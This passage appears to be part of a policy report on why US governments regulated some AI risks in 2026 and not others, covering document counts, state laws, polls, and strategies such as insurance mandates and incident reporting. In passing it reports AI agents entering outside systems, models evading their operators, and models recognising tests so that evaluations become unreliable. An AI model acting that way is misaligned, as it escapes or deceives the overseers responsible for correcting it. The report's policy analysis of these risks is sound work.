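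A fast order to one company under an existing law could fit either the market-stability or the national security account, but the Commerce Department's letter only makes sense as an attempt to keep a capability from foreigners. An official trying to protect payments would want to keep Fable away from anyone likely to attack a bank, including American criminals. The letter would have let an American criminal keep using Fable while barring a harmless foreign student in Boston. The laws behind all three binding federal actions also concern national defence or security, and an intelligence official now leads the government's AI task force.

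Of the three accounts, national security therefore best explains when the federal government imposed binding requirements on AI companies. But the lack of an AI safety law weakens the evidence, because officials who wanted to stop a model quickly for any reason would probably have used export controls. The government's preference for acting on foreign threats also leaves the risk of losing control of AI largely unaddressed.

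### What one year in one country cannot show

The events of 2026 are too few to estimate precisely how often a serious warning leads to a binding order. The year had four serious warnings, counting the April model, the Amazon report, OpenAI's June release and the agent incidents, and one binding order. Even if these were a random sample, the true rate of binding responses could plausibly be anywhere from under 1 percent to about 80 percent. The four cases were also not independent, because one group of officials handled all of them and learned from each.

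The administration was also unusual in that it had promised light regulation, was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, and often preferred personal deals to general rules. A different president might have used the same laws more gently or asked Congress for new ones.

Throughout the year, officials mainly feared cyberattacks, because that was what the new models were good at. Their actions are therefore little evidence of how they would respond to a model that made biological weapons much easier to build.

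Governments outside the United States have different options. The most capable models are American, and PPC Land reports that the European Commission needed the US government's permission before it could examine Mythos. The EU can by law order a model off the European market, but it gained that power only in August.

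## Counts of laws and surveys of the public

Federal action on frontier models in 2026 provides only a handful of cases, all under one president. Counts of laws can cover hundreds of documents, and surveys cover thousands of people, so one unusual event affects their results less. But neither measures legal duties directly.

### How often federal documents mention each risk

Hung and colleagues examined 684 US federal documents on AI whose last major step, such as introduction or enactment, came between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. The documents come from AGORA, an archive run by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). A language model scored each document on 24 risks and 14 economic sectors. For a risk, a score of 1 means no mention, 2 means a few sentences at most, and 3 means a clear description of specific measures, usually at least a paragraph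 long.

The study turns these scores into two measures. Breadth is the share of all 684 documents that mention a risk, and depth is the share of those mentions that come with specific measures. Take "dangerous capabilities", which covers abilities such as weapons development, hacking and deception that could help cause mass harm. Of the 684 documents, 561 do not mention this risk, 83 mention it briefly and 40 describe measures against it:

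breadth = (83 + 40) / 684 = 18.0%

depth = 40 / (83 + 40) = 32.5%

The table gives the same figures for eight of the 24 risks.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Breadth | Documents with specific measures | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security flaws in AI systems | 332 | 48.5% | 73 | 22.0% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18.0% | 40 | 32.5% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 16.4% | 48 | 42.9% |
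| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 12.7% | 37 | 42.5% |
| Exposure to toxic content | 38 | 5.6% | 17 | 44.7% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 5.6% | 10 | 26.3% |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 5.3% | 7 | 19.4% |
| Interactions among AI agents | 9 | 1.3% | 1 | 11.1% |

More documents set out measures on dangerous capabilities, or on cyberattacks and weapons, than on discrimination. We would expect the federal government to write little on these subjects if it treated catastrophic risk purely as a diffuse harm. The documents also mention national security more often than any other sector, in 415 of 684. Loss of control gets much less attention. Only ten documents set out specific measures on the closest category, AI pursuing its own goals. The same split appeared in 2026, when officials issued a binding order over foreign misuse but asked for promises after AI agents entered outside systems.

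*Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (MIT AI Risk Repository, 2026) is a wider study that also draws on CSET's archive, covering more than 1,000 documents. Security, privacy and transparency were again among the most covered risks, and concentration of power and environmental harm were among the least. The MIT AI Risk Repository suggests that a risk may get more coverage if it fits legal concepts that regulators already use. But discrimination fits existing law very well and appears in fewer documents than dangerous capabilities do.

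### The gap in finance and healthcare

Hung and colleagues also compared this coverage with a survey of 272 experts, who rated how vulnerable each sector is to each risk on a scale from 1 to 5. For every pair of risk and sector, they calculated a gap:

gap = (rating − 1) / 4 − share

The first term converts the rating to a scale from 0 to 1. The "share" is the proportion of documents on the risk that also mention the sector. Experts rated finance extremely vulnerable to fraud and scams, so the first term is about 1. Only 20 percent of the documents on fraud mention finance, so the gap is about 0.8.

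Finance has the largest overall gap of any sector. The experts gave it a median rating of 5, the maximum, on 17 of the 24 risks, but only 93 documents mention it. Healthcare appears in 170 documents, but it joins finance at the top of the list when the calculation includes depth.

This is weak evidence against the market-stability hypothesis. A government worried about AI's effect on banks would presumably write about banks, but banks and hospitals already have strict general rules, which the archive mostly leaves out. The documents also stop in January 2026, three months before the Treasury secretary called bank chiefs to discuss Anthropic's new model. Few documents mention more than a few sectors, so nearly every sector shows a gap, and only the ranking is very informative.

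### What a count of documents leaves out

Most bills never become law, but a count of documents gives a failed bill the same weight as a statute. CSET analysed 147 AI-related laws that Congress passed between January 2020 and March 2025, but even enacted laws may impose no obligations on companies. The enacted documents in Hung and colleagues' study include a section on research fellowships in hydrology at the National Weather Service, which took 664 days to pass and lists AI as a possible research topic. Another provides for training government purchasing staff to understand AI. Each counts as one document, as does a major executive order.

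A count of this kind would record the strictest federal action, the June 2026 order against Anthropic, as one document at most, because the order was a private letter based on export control law. The archive also usually excludes general laws, such as the age discrimination law that covered iTutorGroup's hiring software.

Depth has a similar weakness, because it measures how detailed a document is rather than how strongly it binds developers. A voluntary framework with ten pages of procedures would score 3, while a one-sentence statute that let an official ban any dangerous model might score only 2, although developers would fear it far more.

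The language model also makes mistakes. The MIT AI Risk Repository warns that the model tends to find coverage where a document only uses governance vocabulary. The researchers chose the model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, after comparing several models with human reviewers on six documents. If it overstates the coverage of every risk equally, the ranking doesn't change, but six documents are too few to check that.

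### Giving credit for enforcement

A smaller exercise from spring 2026 tried to measure how strongly instruments address each risk, as well as whether they mention it. An independent analyst chose 21 prominent instruments, including the EU AI Act, international declarations and developers' own safety plans, and scored each on 29 risks. An instrument got 0 for ignoring a risk, 1 for mentioning it, 2 for specific provisions, and 3 for provisions backed by audits, penalties, licensing or an oversight body.

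The average score was 0.64 out of 3. When the analyst grouped the risks into eight categories, 58 percent of the scores were 0 and 2 percent were 3. Almost all the top scores went to the EU AI Act and the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms.

Alignment and control of AI systems was the best-covered category, with an average of 1.04, while economic risks came last with 0.30. In Hung and colleagues' study, by contrast, AI pursuing its own goals was one of the least covered risks. The results probably differ because the analyst looked for instruments relevant to frontier AI and included company plans, which deal at length with control. Anthropic's voluntary plan averaged 2.3 in this category, compared with 1.3 for the EU AI Act, so much of the apparent coverage is not legally binding.

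These figures may be unreliable, because the analyst also states that no company plan scored 3 on any risk. An average of 2.3 requires some 3s, so one of the two claims must be wrong. The finding that enforcement is rare is probably more reliable than any individual score, but it predates August 2026, when the European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models.

### State laws by subject

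Counts of enacted state laws avoid some of these problems. Curl and Rozenshtein's figures for 2025 are almost 150 laws from more than 1,200 bills, or about one in eight. The National Conference of State Legislatures had counted about 100 enacted measures in 38 states by that July. The counts differ partly because California's governor signs many bills in the autumn and partly because trackers define AI laws differently.

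The totals hide large differences between subjects:

| Subject | States with a law |
|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes | Nearly all |
| Election deepfakes | More than half |
| Companion chatbots | 11 by June 2026 |
| Frontier models | 3 |

Far more states have acted where victims are easy to identify. But older problems have also had more time to collect laws.

The number of states with a law is also a misleading measure of protection. Idaho's chatbot law mainly protects children in Idaho, and a ban on deepfakes in 25 states leaves people in the other 25 without one. But when a frontier developer publishes a safety plan to satisfy California, everyone can read it, and a model made safer for one state is usually safer in the others. Three frontier laws may therefore affect most of the leading American developers.

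### Does public attention predict regulation?

If attention drives regulation, laws should become more common after the public takes an interest in AI. Another analyst tested this using worldwide news coverage, Google searches and a hand-made list of regulatory events from 2015 to 2025, and collected similar data on nuclear energy for comparison.

AI regulation sped up after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The list contains about 0.15 events a month before the release and one a month afterwards. The increase came while news coverage of AI was at its most positive, which fits poorly with the idea that only frightening news leads to regulation. Governments may also respond to a technology because it has become important, or because they want to set the rules before a rival does.

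The statistical tests were inconclusive about whether attention predicts regulation. News coverage did not improve the prediction once the analyst accounted for searches. But the tests could not show whether searches led to regulation or whether searches, news and laws all rose together because AI was improving.

The data were unlikely to settle the question. The monthly rates imply only about 50 regulatory events in eleven years, and a guideline counts as much as a ban. Most of the change also came after a single event, the release of ChatGPT, a product that people could search for and legislators could regulate. A better test would use a period in which attention rose and fell several times while the technology changed little.

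One result was clearer, though it concerns journalists rather than legislators. A rise in searches predicted more positive news coverage (p = 0.006, meaning that chance alone would produce a pattern this strong about six times in 1,000), but coverage did not predict searches (p = 0.905). This suggests that journalists were following public interest in AI at least as much as creating it.

The analyst's timeline also suggests that governments act sooner when they already have legal authority. Italy's privacy regulator used existing privacy law to restrict ChatGPT about 120 days after its release. President Biden's reporting order, also based on an existing law, came 334 days after the release. European legislators agreed on the AI Act after 373 days, even though they had been working on it since 2021.

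### What Americans want from AI regulation

Recent polls show strong support for regulation. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 86 percent of American adults supported making AI developers meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9 percent were opposed. The result is more convincing because the question mentions a drawback, but that drawback would mostly affect developers. Respondents might answer differently if they expected to lose a product they use.

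In the same poll, 73 percent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. When asked which worried them more, 52 percent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents. The survey followed public warnings about rogue agents, which may have raised the figure for agents.

A poll in early 2025 already found majority support for strict rules. The AI Policy Institute, a group that favours regulation, ran it for Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds*. In the poll, 73 percent supported compulsory safety and security measures together with approval from a government board before release, and 7 percent preferred no regulation of developers. Because the question combined several measures, someone who wanted only the security standards might still have chosen the option that included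 prior approval.

Few polls ask people to compare harms. An AP-NORC survey of 2,140 adults, conducted from 24 to 28 September 2026, comes close. It asked how important various goals should be in the government's approach to AI. About eight in ten respondents said that keeping AI under human control was extremely or very important, and about as many said the same about protecting workers (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About half said the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer did about competing with China.

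These two top goals correspond roughly to job loss and loss of control, two of the risks that American law addresses most weakly. Public opinion therefore does not explain the order in which risks are regulated. The match is imperfect, however, because "human control" could mean preventing an AI takeover or having a doctor check a diagnosis.

Party differences depend on the question. In an Annenberg survey of 1,330 adults, conducted in February and March 2026 (Annenberg Public Policy Center, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), two-thirds of Americans thought the government had done too little about AI, with little difference between the parties (ScienceBlog, *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse*). By September, 53 percent of Democrats but only 29 percent of Republicans called AI's risks very serious (YouGov, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising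 quickly*, 2026). In the AP-NORC survey, 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026).

Between 2023 and 2026, the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42 to 61 percent, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45 to 44 percent, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. This gap is a bad sign for campaigners who need Republican votes, although support for keeping AI under human control remains similar in both parties.

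### Agreement is not priority

People can support a rule without caring enough to vote on it. After the November 2026 midterms, the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan said AI came last among the reasons for people's votes, at 1 percent. But when asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. Mills (2026) reports both findings in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*.

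Suppose 1 percent of voters choose a candidate based on AI alone, and they split as in the Quinnipiac poll, with 86 percent for safety standards and 9 percent against. A legislator who backs the standards gains 0.86 percentage points and loses 0.09, a net gain of about 0.8 points. A hostile advertising campaign could easily lose the legislator more than that. If 5 percent of voters chose this way, the net gain would be nearly four points, and opposing the standards would be dangerous in a close race.

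The 1 percent figure probably understates AI's influence. A voter worried about losing her job to AI might name the economy as her main reason. AI could also be the second or third reason for many people. And voters cannot reward a position on AI safety if both candidates in their district ignore the subject.

Voters did act when AI infrastructure itself was on the ballot. Mills reports that the side opposing data centre development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests in November. A data centre's neighbours are a concentrated interest, since they expect noise, higher power bills or a strain on the water supply, and they have a specific building to vote against. Their votes are weak evidence of how they would judge a rule on pathogens or loss of control.

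An experiment in Britain suggests that the risk of human extinction does especially little to motivate people to act. In March 2026 Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest, had 3,467 adults read about different AI harms and measured their willingness to act on them. Environmental damage was the most motivating harm. On a scale that set it at 100, job loss scored 58 and human extinction scored 14. By the end, more than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. Signing takes only a moment, so it doesn't show who would still be campaigning a year later.

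Regulation of catastrophic risk therefore has wide public support, but that support puts little pressure on politicians. They can back a safety bill without upsetting many voters, but few voters will punish them for letting it fail in committee.

### Do present and future harms compete?

Critics of AI safety campaigns often say that talk of extinction distracts people from existing harms, such as discrimination and misinformation. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in three experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They also found that most people worry more about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

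Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned some participants to read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat and others to read about its present harms or its benefits, then asked them all how concerned they were about various risks. Those who had read about existential risk became more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about present harms.

This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry to divide among AI's risks. A parent can fear both a manipulative chatbot and an engineered pandemic. But the experiments measured concern soon after people read a few headlines. Years of news about extinction could have a different effect, especially if it displaced stories about biased software.

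People can worry about several AI risks at once, but legislators have limited time, and the House already had a backlog of AI bills in September. A legislator who cares equally about chatbots and pathogens still has to decide which bill to push for a vote. Hoes and Gilardi's results cannot show how legislators make that choice, because readers of headlines never face it.

State laws offer some evidence that regulating chatbots does not prevent a state from regulating frontier models. California enacted its frontier law and its first companion chatbot law within weeks of each other in 2025, and New York has also passed both. But these states regulate technology heavily, and they might have passed stricter frontier laws if they had spent less time on chatbots. Congress passed a law on sexual deepfakes and none on frontier models, but it might not have regulated frontier models even without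 the deepfake law.

Local scandals could provide a better test, since a deepfake case at a school can push a deepfake bill to the top of one state's agenda but not a similar state's. If frontier bills then did worse in the states with scandals, that would suggest the two kinds of bill compete for legislators' time. If frontier bills did better there, the deepfake bills probably helped them.

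## Strategies for getting catastrophic risk regulated, and the case against them

People who want binding rules on catastrophic AI risk have at least five strategies. They can extend laws about present harms, recruit banks and insurers as allies, keep a bill ready for the next disaster, make near misses public, or press officials to use powers they already have. Some critics would rather put the effort into making society harder to damage.

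### Extending laws about present harms

Laws on chatbots, deepfakes and hiring software have already created reporting duties, outside audits and offices that enforce them. Amending an existing law is often easier than passing a new one, so campaigners could later ask legislators to extend these laws to pathogens or loss of control. Connor Leahy's plan to outlaw deepfakes first also relies on politicians getting used to regulating AI.

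Worries about children did much to get Britain's Online Safety Act passed. Ministers can now expand it by adding offences to its priority list, and the regulator Ofcom can revise its codes, both without a new act of Parliament. But this expansion has mostly concerned what people see online, so it has given Ofcom little practice in testing AI models for biological capabilities.

Michael Dickens wants a worldwide ban on superintelligent AI until someone can prove it safe. In *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?*, Dickens (2026) looked for evidence that weak rules lead to strong ones and found examples for and against. Even where a strict law followed a mild one, a change in public attitudes may have caused both. The most rigorous research he found was a 1983 review of the foot-in-the-door effect, in which agreeing to a small request makes people more likely to agree to a large one.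 The review found mixed results, and sometimes the opposite effect. Dickens also worries about regulation fatigue, in which politicians ask why they need more rules when they already have some. He still welcomes weak laws, but he would rather campaign for strong ones because there may not be much time.

Even if legislators are willing to extend a law, its tools may not suit the new problem.

| Tool | Use against a present harm | Use against catastrophic risk | Does it transfer? |
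|---|---|---|---|
| Removal within 48 hours | Taking down an intimate image | Withdrawing a dangerous model | Poorly, if people have copied the model |
| Identity checks | Keeping children off some chatbots | Limiting advanced biology help to known researchers | Partly |
| Outside audits | Comparing how hiring software treats different groups | Testing a model for dangerous abilities | Rules on independence do, methods don't |
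| Incident reports | Recording conversations about suicide | Recording models that evade their operators | Mostly |
| Enforcement office | Lawyers and investigators | Biologists and security engineers too | Partly |

An inspector can check whether a platform removed images on time by sampling past requests. If the platform was late with 50 of 1,000, its failure rate is about 5 percent. Testing for a rare catastrophe is harder. If a tester tries 1,000 times to get a model's help with a pathogen and fails every time, she can be 95 percent confident only that the success rate is below about three in 1,000. Criminals who made 10,000 similar attempts might still succeed up to about 30 times.

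### When a weak rule lowers safety

Laws about present harms often apply to the company that sells a chatbot or uses hiring software, and require less of the company that built the underlying model. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how such a rule can make products less safe. It uses a game-theoretic model, in which each player does what is best for itself given what the others will do.

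The game has two companies. A general developer builds an AI model, and a specialist adapts it for one market, such as software that summarises doctors' notes. It goes as follows:

1. The regulator announces a minimum safety standard for one company or both.
2. The companies agree how to split the revenue.
3. The developer decides how much safety to build in, and pays for it.
4. The specialist decides how much safety to add, and pays for that.
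5. The companies share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the finished product.

Either company can walk away, in which case neither earns anything. In the simplest version, with every cost and revenue figure set at 1, the payoffs are:

Developer's payoff = developer's share × final safety − (safety built in)²

Specialist's payoff = specialist's share × final safety − (safety added)²

The formulas square the costs because each further improvement costs more than the last.

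Suppose the companies split the revenue equally. An extra unit of safety then earns each company half a unit, so each invests until further improvement would cost it more than it earns. Each company stops at 0.25, so the finished product reaches a safety level of 0.50, and each company earns 0.1875.

Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist to deliver a safety level of at least 0.49, which is lower than the product's current level. The developer can then spend nothing on safety and leave all the work to the specialist. The specialist will do it, because complying earns it 0.0049 and walking away earns it nothing. Safety falls to 0.49, and the developer's payoff rises to 0.245.

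| Standard | Safety built in by developer | Final safety | Developer's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.49 for the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.0049 |
| 0.5 for the developer, 1 for the specialist | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In Laufer and colleagues' worked example, the companies can also renegotiate their shares once they know the standard. The developer gets about 88 percent of the revenue and a payoff of 0.37, almost double what it earned without the rule. The specialist earns nothing, and safety is again 0.49.

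A lower standard can reduce safety by much more than 0.01. If the companies split the revenue equally, any standard between 0.375 and 0.50 lowers safety to that standard, so a standard of 0.38 would cut safety by about a quarter. Below 0.375, the developer does better by investing as before, so the rule changes nothing. A standard of 0.50 or more can't backfire, because any product the companies sell must be at least as safe as the one they would have sold without the rule. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this kind, some weak standard will backfire whenever both companies get a share of the revenue.

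Standards for both companies can leave everyone better off, as the last row of the table shows. A voluntary agreement would not achieve this. Once the developer had built in 0.5, the specialist would earn more by adding only 0.25 than by adding the 0.5 it had promised. The developer would expect this and invest less. A law makes the promise believable, which gives honest companies a reason to ask for regulation.

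Benjamin Laufer explains in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* (2026) that the model does not measure the effect of any existing law. The model also assumes that customers pay more for safer products. A hospital may pay more for reliable summaries, but hardly anyone pays extra for a model that is less likely to help a stranger start a pandemic. If companies would do almost nothing about that risk without a law, a standard could backfire only if it required almost nothing.

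The result is therefore a stronger warning about rules for hiring software and chatbots than about SB 53 or the RAISE Act, which apply directly to the general developer. The result would matter for catastrophic risk if legislators extended a chatbot law to require companies that sell the finished product to test whether it helps users with pathogens, but added no requirements for the general developer.

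### Will legislators still be able to tighten the rules?

A weak rule that does no harm may still disappoint its supporters if legislators cannot strengthen it later. Steven Callander (2024) explains why they might lose that power in *Regulating AI: The Race Between Policymakers and the Rise of a New Interest Group*, a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) chapter. Legislators learn what AI does to society mainly by letting people use it. But as people use it more, the industry grows and gains political power. By the time legislators know which rule they want, companies may be able to block it.

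Suppose a crude rule would prevent half of some harm and has a 40 percent chance of passing today. A better rule would prevent all of it, but nobody will know how to write it for five years, and by then the industry will be more powerful and the rule will have only a 10 percent chance of passing. Trying now prevents 20 percent of the harm on average, and waiting prevents 10 percent. If the industry's power did not grow, waiting could prevent 40 percent, minus whatever harm occurred in the meantime.

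Callander suggests creating an AI agency before the industry becomes too strong. The obstacles to passing a law in the US Senate would then also make the agency hard to abolish. He asks how different finance might look if Congress had created its consumer protection agency before the misconduct that led to it. A cheaper option is to decide in advance which existing agency is responsible, so that companies can't choose the most lenient one. He admits that companies could capture either kind of agency.

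His other idea is to keep the industry politically divided. A company's influence depends on its money, its popularity, and how many voters rely on it and where they live. Regulators could try to keep the richest AI companies separate from those with the most workers and the most popular products. Rivals that lobby against each other may also reveal risks that a united industry would hide.

The evidence since 2024 is mixed. Colorado weakened its law and the European Union delayed its rules on high-risk systems after businesses objected, as one would expect from Callander's argument. But members of Congress proposed stricter frontier bills during 2026 even as AI companies spent heavily on elections. The industry was also divided, with Anthropic funding the opponents of a group backed by OpenAI's president.

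Early rules can also lock in the wrong technology. Callander expects the first successful companies to lobby for standards that suit their own methods, which pressures later companies to copy them. This is a good reason to let an agency update safety tests instead of listing them in a statute. New York's AI office has that kind of power, but companies have more reason to capture an agency that has more freedom.

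### Giving companies a reason to care now

Regulating catastrophic risk would have more organised supporters if the risk cost somebody money today. Presenting AI as a threat to banks gets the attention of senior officials, as the Treasury's meeting with bank chiefs in April 2026 showed. Hospitals and power companies have lobbyists too. But these industries mainly want protection from cyberattacks, so they have little reason to use their influence to push for rules against loss of control. Legislators might also think they had dealt with AI once payment systems were safer.

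Insurance could bring in more allies, because it turns a possible future loss into a premium that someone pays this year. But American insurers have mostly tried to avoid the risk. Insurance Journal (2026) describes three standard clauses that exclude harms from generative AI from ordinary business liability policies. The insurer Berkley has written a broader exclusion for policies that cover mistakes by directors and professionals. More insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use the standard clauses, but by July nobody knew how many would use them. Insurers have reason to worry, since one study found nearly eleven times as many AI-related lawsuits in 2025 as in 2021. Some British insurers are instead adding explicit AI cover, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*.

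Insurance exclusions for AI might help campaigners. If a hospital's policy no longer covers AI mistakes, the hospital bears the loss and has more reason to demand safer models, or a law that makes developers pay. John Doyle, head of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). But an exclusion also removes the insurer's reason to reduce the risk, and the hospital might instead lobby for a cap on its own liability.

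These exclusions mostly concern everyday harms. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines catastrophic harms. Cristian Trout works for a company that insures AI, so he has an interest in the answer. He finds that existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, which leaves the economy largely uninsured against an AI catastrophe. He puts commercial cover at no more than about $20 billion for one company. Commercial insurers cannot cover extinction at all, though Trout expects that precautions against smaller catastrophes would also make extinction less likely.

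Trout wants the law to require insurance, but thinks a badly designed requirement would achieve little. If it applied to many companies, set the minimum cover at only about $100 million and allowed exclusions, insurers would exclude catastrophes and the largest developers would insure themselves through companies they own. He would instead require only frontier developers to buy at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, from an insurer that no single developer owns.

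Ordinary insurers would probably refuse to cover much more than $500 million, so Trout wants developers to set up a jointly owned insurer. If they didn't, the government would make the insurance industry form a pool. A precedent from nuclear power is American Nuclear Insurers, which employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adjusts its premiums based on what it finds.

An insurer like this could reward caution by charging safer developers less. Suppose it charged most developers $200 million a year (10 percent) for $2 billion of cover, but charged $120 million (6 percent) to a developer with better safety controls. That developer would save money if the controls cost less than $80 million a year. The insurer might also become the organised interest group that catastrophic risk regulation lacks, because insurers sometimes lobby for stricter rules on the companies they cover.

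But nobody has data on past AI catastrophes, so the first premiums would be partly guesswork. Developers would probably fight a compulsory premium of that size as hard as any other expensive rule. Campaigners would therefore have to win a difficult vote on compulsory insurance before they had the insurers' support that was supposed to help them win such votes.

Liability already gives developers some reason to be careful. Ball calls it America's default way of governing frontier AI, because developers almost certainly face lawsuits for at least some harms under existing law. But courts act after the damage is done, and *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) accepts that lawsuits cannot prevent every harm and must be combined with regulation.

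The insurer's incentives also depend on the legal standard. Under negligence, a company pays only if it was not careful enough, and courts often judge care by what the rest of the industry does. Trout warns that an insurer covering the whole industry would then have a reason to keep industry standards low. Under strict liability, a company pays however careful it was, so the insurer would save money whenever it prevented an accident.

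### Keeping a bill ready for the next disaster

Congress already had a bill in progress or due before the disasters that led to the laws of 1938, 1962 and 1986. This timing is the best evidence for drafting a law early. Supporters of frontier AI regulation have several drafts, which legislators can reintroduce after the current bills expire in January 2027.

Legislators who act quickly in a crisis can pass the wrong law. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan describe a bill that Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced after the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995. Its first draft would have criminalized sharing any bomb-making information online. The law that eventually passed covered only people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime. In that case, legislators had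 time to correct the mistake before the bill became law.

*Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* imagines a frightening film about AI leading the United States to pass a law that bans anything in doubt. The essay warns that such heavy rules can leave the regulating country with less power. It also points out that governments are hard to correct. For example, America's main environmental review law, as applied, has exemptions that speed up oil and gas projects but none for many similar renewable energy projects.

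A bill that experts have debated for years should be better than one written in a week. But legislators may pass only the parts that concern the latest disaster, as Congress did with drug safety in 1938. Campaigners could make this less likely by drafting testing and security duties that apply to every catastrophic risk, so that legislators could not easily separate the risks.

This strategy only works if the first disaster is small enough that legislators can still act afterward. Suppose accidents that frighten legislators but do limited damage are nine times as common as irreversible ones. The chance that the first serious accident is irreversible is then one in ten. If better safeguards prevent half of the small accidents but none of the irreversible ones, that chance rises to about 18 percent. The safeguards reduce the total danger, but they also make it less likely that a small accident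 will come first and serve as a warning.

### Making near misses public

In the autumn of 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Washington descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain in Virginia. United warned its own pilots, but other airlines did not hear about the incident. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The US government later set up a national system for reporting near misses.

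Reports of AI near misses could help developers learn from each other and alarm legislators before anyone dies. The best evidence for this strategy is that members of Congress drafted stricter bills after developers disclosed in 2026 that their agents had entered outside systems.

Some critics of AI regulation also support incident reports. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor list them, along with whistleblower protection, among measures that would help however AI develops. Dickens is less enthusiastic because he thinks incident reports rely too much on luck. There may be no incident before a catastrophe, or one may go unnoticed or come too late. He puts more hope in tests of dangerous abilities, though he thinks other campaigners overrate them, and a model that recognises a test can make the results unreliable.

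A reporting duty can also discourage companies from looking for problems. Suppose a developer's monitoring finds 20 incidents a year, and each published report costs it $5 million in lost business. Switching off enough monitoring to halve the number of reports would save it $50 million a year. A law would therefore have to require the monitoring as well as the reports, and punish a company more for hiding an incident than for having one.

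Aviation has a different solution, but it does not fit this strategy well. Pilots report their mistakes partly because the system keeps their names confidential and usually protects them from penalties for honest errors. But a confidential report cannot alarm voters. Officials could describe an AI incident without naming the company, but with so few frontier developers, readers could often guess which one it was. Regular reports of minor escapes might also lead the public to think escapes are normal.

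### Relying on powers officials already have

Officials who already have legal authority can act without waiting for a disaster or winning a vote in Congress. The export controls of June 2026 took effect within days, but they ended within weeks and may have been meant partly to punish one company.

Kapoor and Narayanan describe three features that make a government intervention extraordinary: it acts on harm that people expect but have not yet seen, it restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and it bypasses the normal lawmaking process. The more of these features an intervention has, the better its justification should be. The June order had all three. Kapoor and Narayanan also explain that presidents like such orders because so many people can block American legislation that acting alone looks like the only way to get anything done.

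This makes favouritism a serious risk. When an order takes one developer's model offline, that developer's customers can move to a rival, so a president who chooses which developer to restrict can reward a friend. Developers then have a reason to please the president as well as improve their safeguards. Published criteria, a time limit and approval by a second authority, which bank rescues already require, would reduce the risk.

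Callander's proposal to assign authority in advance would make emergency powers less improvised. Legislators would decide before an emergency who may act, on what evidence and for how long. A statute is also harder to undo than a presidential order. But campaigners turn to existing authority because they cannot get a statute through Congress, and Callander's proposal would require one.

### Resilience instead of restrictions

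Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should concentrate on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Governments would help schools, hospitals and power companies find and fix their security flaws so that they can resist cyberattacks. They would also screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials to guard against biological attacks. An attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as a model's advice, so there are several chances to stop an attack.

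They argue that restrictions on AI models rely too much on a single barrier. Many organisations know how to build capable models, and openly released models are only months behind the best closed ones. If a licensing system keeps a dangerous ability from criminals for six months and nobody improves the defences in that time, the system has only postponed the danger. Strict limits on who may build AI could also concentrate power in a few companies.

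Software security partly supports Kapoor and Narayanan. For years, anyone has been able to download tools that find software flaws far faster than an unaided person can. Defenders used these tools to repair their own systems, and governments didn't have to ban them. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that similar changes in the past were painful, and that for a while 15-year-olds could take down major websites. A similar period with pathogens could kill a great many people.

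Although they emphasise resilience, they are not opposed to all government action. They consider US chip export controls a modest step, and think that testing models before release could give defenders useful time. Some people who see AI as far more dangerous also agree with part of their programme. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* calls their view of AI as merely a new tool "deeply wrong", but accepts that their policy conclusions may be correct, because a country must not slow its defences while its adversaries improve their attacks.

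Resilience has a political advantage because developers have little reason to oppose a programme that taxpayers fund. But voters gave presidents no detectable credit for preparing for natural disasters, and Kapoor and Narayanan themselves call the government's record on resilience "underwhelming". Resilience also works better against some dangers than others. A well-defended power grid resists attackers, and DNA screening can stop criminals, whether or not they use AI. Resilience could also contain a small loss-of-control accident, but a system capable of outwitting its operators might find a weakness that nobody had thought to defend.

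### Should governments wait for evidence?

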